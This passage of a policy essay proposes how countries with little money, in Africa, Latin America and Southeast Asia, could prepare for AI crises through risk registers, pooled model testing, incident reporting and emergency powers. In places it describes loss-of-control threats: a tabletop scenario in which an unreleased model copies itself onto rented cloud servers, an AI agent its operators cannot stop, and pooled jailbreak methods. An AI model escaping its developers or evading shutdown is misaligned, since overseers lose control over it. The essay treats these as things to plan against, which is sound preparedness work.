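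A high rank on a risk register doesn't guarantee useful preparation either. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, recall that pandemic influenza topped Britain's register from 2008 to 2020. The plans still did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, the defining feature of COVID-19. They also report that the assessment behind the British register leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. The two-year limit would exclude a dangerous loss of control over AI that an official expected in five years.

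Britain's risk assessment includes AI as a chronic pressure that affects other risks, rather than as an emergency in its own right. This makes some sense for pandemics. A hospital needs the same beds and oxygen whether or not an AI model helped design the virus, so it may be enough to raise the likelihood given in the pandemic entry. But the assessment has no existing entry that could be adjusted in the same way to cover loss of control of AI.

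In much of Latin America, national risk plans may not even cover pandemics. ORCG found that only Ecuador, Panama and Uruguay considered epidemics in their plans, each briefly. None of the five countries that led the region on AI governance (Brazil, Chile, Argentina, Colombia and Peru) had included AI risks in its plans. That finding is about three years old. There doesn't appear to be a similar survey for Africa, Asia or the Gulf. Some governments keep their risk registers secret, so a few may list AI without outsiders knowing.

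ORCG blames these gaps on a tendency to prepare for familiar, domestic and immediate threats. It wants each ministry to be responsible for the catastrophic risks in its field, the disaster agency to supervise, and an independent commission to audit both. Without that separation of roles, an assessment can easily include a risk that nobody has money to act on.

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking what a government must be able to do in many different crises, which avoids the argument about likelihood. They take four classes of threat (biological, cyber, loss of control and concentration of power) and vary three features within each, such as whether somebody intended the harm. Each feature has two options, so there are eight scenarios per class and up to 32 in all. Raters then judge whether a given capability, such as shutting down a deployed system, would be usable, effective and necessary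 in each scenario.

A full assessment of the 65 listed capabilities would take about 2,000 judgements. The pilot covered 13 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and its results are tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the capabilities useful in the most scenarios, but coordination rarely ended a crisis by itself. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all 12 would work at once only 28% of the time.

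A small disaster agency can't do 2,000 ratings, but it can write three or four entries and give each an owner. These could cover an AI-assisted attack on a named service, an engineered outbreak, and an AI agent that its operators can't stop. For an event with no precedent, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests tracing how the harm would come about, then comparing it with a similar past event and noting the differences. Officials could give the likelihood as a range and rank the entry by impact. They should also vary the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 American planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities drawn from them.

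### One testing body or many?

Risk registers need evidence about AI models, and few countries could produce it alone. Suppose ten governments can each spend $400,000 a year. Each could employ about four people, too few to cover biology, cyber security and several languages. If they pooled the money, they could employ 30 people and have $1 million left for computers, secure storage and translation. Native speakers could work from their own countries.

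Pooling would also be faster. Wiaterek and colleagues point out that national AI governance plans span 12 to 24 months or more, whereas the Council could call together existing African experts immediately. A permanent team could then grow out of groups such as Kenya's ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute in South Africa.

An institute's choice of models to test matters as much as its size. Segun and colleagues want theirs to test locally developed models and to obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. If money runs short, the institute may favour local models, because they will be easier to obtain and their developers more willing to help, but the worst risks are more likely to come from foreign frontier models.

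A single institute would also pass its mistakes on to every member, and its host could pressure it. The Africa AI Council exists to promote AI and, as its advisers expected, will probably avoid heavy regulation, so a testing team inside it would need its own budget and the right to publish. In Southeast Asia, the SAFER taskforce would close or merge into an existing working group after a review unless members renewed it by consensus. This rule is meant to prevent bureaucracy, but it would let one government block renewal. Requiring a majority vote to close the taskforce would be safer.

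National institutes know their hospitals and power grids better, and a minister is more likely to listen to them. Chua and colleagues suggest a compromise in which countries with more capacity, such as Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines, lead the research and others adopt the results. This would spare Laos the expense of doing the research itself, but Singapore would tend to choose the research questions. They also suggest letting willing members go ahead without the rest, as ASEAN already does in some economic matters.

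On balance, countries in a region with little money should pool their testing and leave registers, emergency plans and legal powers with national governments. Wiaterek and colleagues expect their task force to become a forum for exchanging knowledge as national units mature. Malawi or Honduras may never need a full unit, so the pooled body should be permanent for them.

Latin America might settle its argument over leadership by using regional disaster bodies instead of CEPAL or Mercosur. Central America, the Andean countries and the Caribbean already have such bodies, and ORCG wants joint response mechanisms of this kind to cover global catastrophic risks too. Brazil's proposed institute could do the testing for several neighbours.

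### Getting hold of the models

The pooled team could test open models and, once they were on sale, closed models through an ordinary paid account, though the developer might suspend the account over repeated questions about nerve agents. To test a closed model before release or with its safeguards switched off, the team would need an agreement with the developer.

In return, the region can have native speakers check models' refusals in Quechua, Oromo and Khmer, which few developers can do, and report failures privately. Most developers would rather hear about a failure that way than read about it after release. Segun and colleagues want their forum to negotiate collectively with technology companies over security safeguards, and early access could be part of the same deal. Wiaterek and colleagues add that members of the international network of safety institutes learn about risks they would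 not otherwise hear about. They describe Africa as excluded from the network, which overlooks Kenya's membership. Kenya has no obvious duty to pass information on to Ghana, but a regional agreement could create one.

Early access is useless if the tests take too long. Twenty people, each checking 40 answers an hour for 35 hours a week, would need more than five weeks to check 150,000. If the developer allows ten days, the team should have a short set of its most serious questions ready and leave the rest until after release.

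Such agreements can also make a tester less useful. A confidentiality clause might stop the team from warning the ministries that fund it. After a few years, the team may soften its findings for fear of losing access to the next model. The contract should therefore let the team warn member governments of a severe danger at any time, even if it can't publish the details.

### Reporting incidents

Most countries could add AI incidents to the work of an existing computer emergency team. Segun and colleagues count 39 African countries with laws on cyber security or cybercrime and 36 with data protection laws, which could supply some of the legal authority. The team would need a common reporting form, a phone line staffed at night, and the right to share reports across borders.

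The shared taxonomy becomes useful when countries report incidents on a common form. Suppose the same medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses in three neighbouring countries, four times in each. One country files the cases as medical errors, another as software faults and the third as consumer complaints. Each sees four unrelated problems, and nobody connects all twelve cases. If all three countries recorded the model's name and version, a clerk could easily link them.

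Chua and colleagues suggest pooling data such as accident logs from self-driving cars, misdiagnoses by medical AI, and tricks that make language models ignore their instructions. Hospitals would have to remove patients' details first. The team would also have to restrict working attack methods to a few specialists, because criminals could use a shared library of ways to defeat safeguards.

Reporting fails when the people who know about an incident have no duty to report it. A clinic can report what it saw, but only the developer can report that an agent behaved strangely during training in California. Australia plans to require frontier companies to report incidents. A small country could copy the wording of that requirement, or ask Australia to pass on reports of incidents that affect its neighbours.

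### Finding the shared model

The agenda would need reports of past incidents and a dependency map showing what might fail next and how many services would fail with it. Bank, energy and health regulators would collect the information because they can require answers, and the disaster agency would combine it.

A list of contracts isn't enough. In this invented example, five payment companies buy fraud filters from four suppliers.

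| Payment company | Share of payments | Supplier | Model inside the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 1 | X |
| B | 25% | 2 | X |
| C | 20% | 3 | Y |
| D | 12% | 4 | X |
| E | 8% | 4 | X |

Three of the four filters use model X, so one bad update to it could stop 80% of payments. The largest supplier's share of payments, 35%, understates that risk. The regulator needs to ask each company which model its supplier uses, where the model runs, and how long the company could work without it.

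Of the four proposals, ORCG's comes closest to this because it calls for monitoring AI in public services and critical infrastructure. Segun and colleagues describe the same problem in the underlying cloud services, which African organisations rent from foreign companies. Huawei alone plans to invest $430 million in data centres on the continent.

Maps of which AI models suppliers use go out of date quickly, since a supplier can switch models overnight without telling its customers. Regulators could require contracts to oblige suppliers to announce such changes. They also have to keep the maps secure, because an attacker could use them to choose targets.

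### Plans, and the power to carry them out

According to ORCG, Costa Rica wrote its emergency plan for cyberattacks after attackers hit thirty public institutions in 2022 and the government declared a state of emergency, which obliged the national emergency commission to prepare one. Other countries could prepare their plans before an attack, with a one-day exercise.

Mengesha and colleagues describe a scenario that would suit a tabletop exercise, in which an unreleased model copies itself from its developer's systems onto rented cloud computers. Suppose some of those computers are in Nairobi. Participants would have to say who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would consult, and what law would let it order the data centre to shut the machines down. If no such law exists, the exercise will have revealed an important gap at little cost.

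The African early warning system would instead scan social media, messaging and radio for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation, so that journalists and peacebuilders could respond before violence spread. This could save lives, but it would not warn of a pathogen or a failing payment network. It is also open to abuse. Segun and colleagues cite a report that Nigeria's government sought access to Twitter's systems so that it could delete posts. A government like that should not control a continent-wide monitor of political speech, so an independent body would have to run the system. The system also should not read private messages.

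Response plans need money that is available as soon as a disaster happens. ORCG cites an estimate that insurance programmes failed to cover 60% of historical losses from natural catastrophes, 85% of those from cyber incidents and 99% of those from outbreaks. Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru share a catastrophe bond that covers earthquakes. Extending it to AI would be difficult because investors and governments could argue for years about whether AI caused a blackout, whereas instruments can measure an earthquake's magnitude within minutes. A modest emergency fund that ministers can release quickly would be simpler.

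Legal power is the part most likely to be missing. ORCG proposes that market regulators inspect AI systems and order providers to fix or withdraw any that pose an unacceptable risk. A regional body can only recommend such measures, so each country needs its own law and a named official who can enforce it.

Developers' safety frameworks work by "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a certain capability, the company applies certain safeguards. Mengesha and colleagues want states to prepare in the same way. A government might decide in advance that if the regional team found a closed model giving working help with a nerve agent, it would:

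- have a second specialist confirm the result and call the developer within two days;
- tell public bodies to stop using the model within a week if the developer had not fixed it;
- order local providers to suspend access if the danger continued.

Suspending access to an open model would achieve little because copies would already be widely available. Powers to require suppliers of chemicals and laboratory equipment to check their customers more strictly would be more useful.

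Powers like these can also do harm. A president could suspend a chatbot a week before an election and call it a safety measure. Orders should lapse after, say, 14 days unless a court extends them, and the government should have to publish its reasons.

### An order for a region with little money

The sequence below is a synthesis. No single proposal contains it, the dates are only suggestions, and no region has tried it.

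| When | Step | Who | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–3 | Name one responsible official per country; convene existing experts | Governments and a regional host | Wiaterek and colleagues |
| Months 3–6 | Agree on a common incident form and contact list | Computer emergency teams | Ebner and colleagues, Chua and colleagues |
| Months 6–12 | Hold one joint exercise; write register entries with owners | Disaster agencies | ORCG, Mengesha and colleagues |
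| Year 2 | Map shared models in payments, power and hospitals | Sector regulators | ORCG |
| Year 2 | Test open models in local languages | Pooled team | Segun and colleagues |
| Year 3 | Negotiate early access to closed models | Pooled team and ministers | Segun and colleagues, Wiaterek and colleagues |

In the first year, lawyers should start drafting the powers to act, since legislation takes longest. The exercise will show them which powers are missing.

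The steps are in this order mainly because of cost. If eight countries each paid $100,000 a year, the $800,000 would cover about six people across a secretariat and a testing team, plus some computing time. The first year costs much less because it mainly requires the time of officials whom governments already employ. The early steps also make the later ones cheaper, because the team can use incident reports and dependency maps to decide which models to test first.

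This order leaves the worst dangers until last. A region that spends its first year on forms and contact lists won't have tested whether any model gives dangerous help with pathogens. From the first month, the named officials can partly make up for this by asking developers and the British, American and Singaporean institutes for their biological and cyber test results, and recording who refuses.

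Foreign grants often last only a year or two, which is another reason to begin with things that will outlast them. If the money ran out after twelve months, the region would have no testing team, but it would still have the contact list, the incident form and a few register entries, each with a ministry's name beside it.
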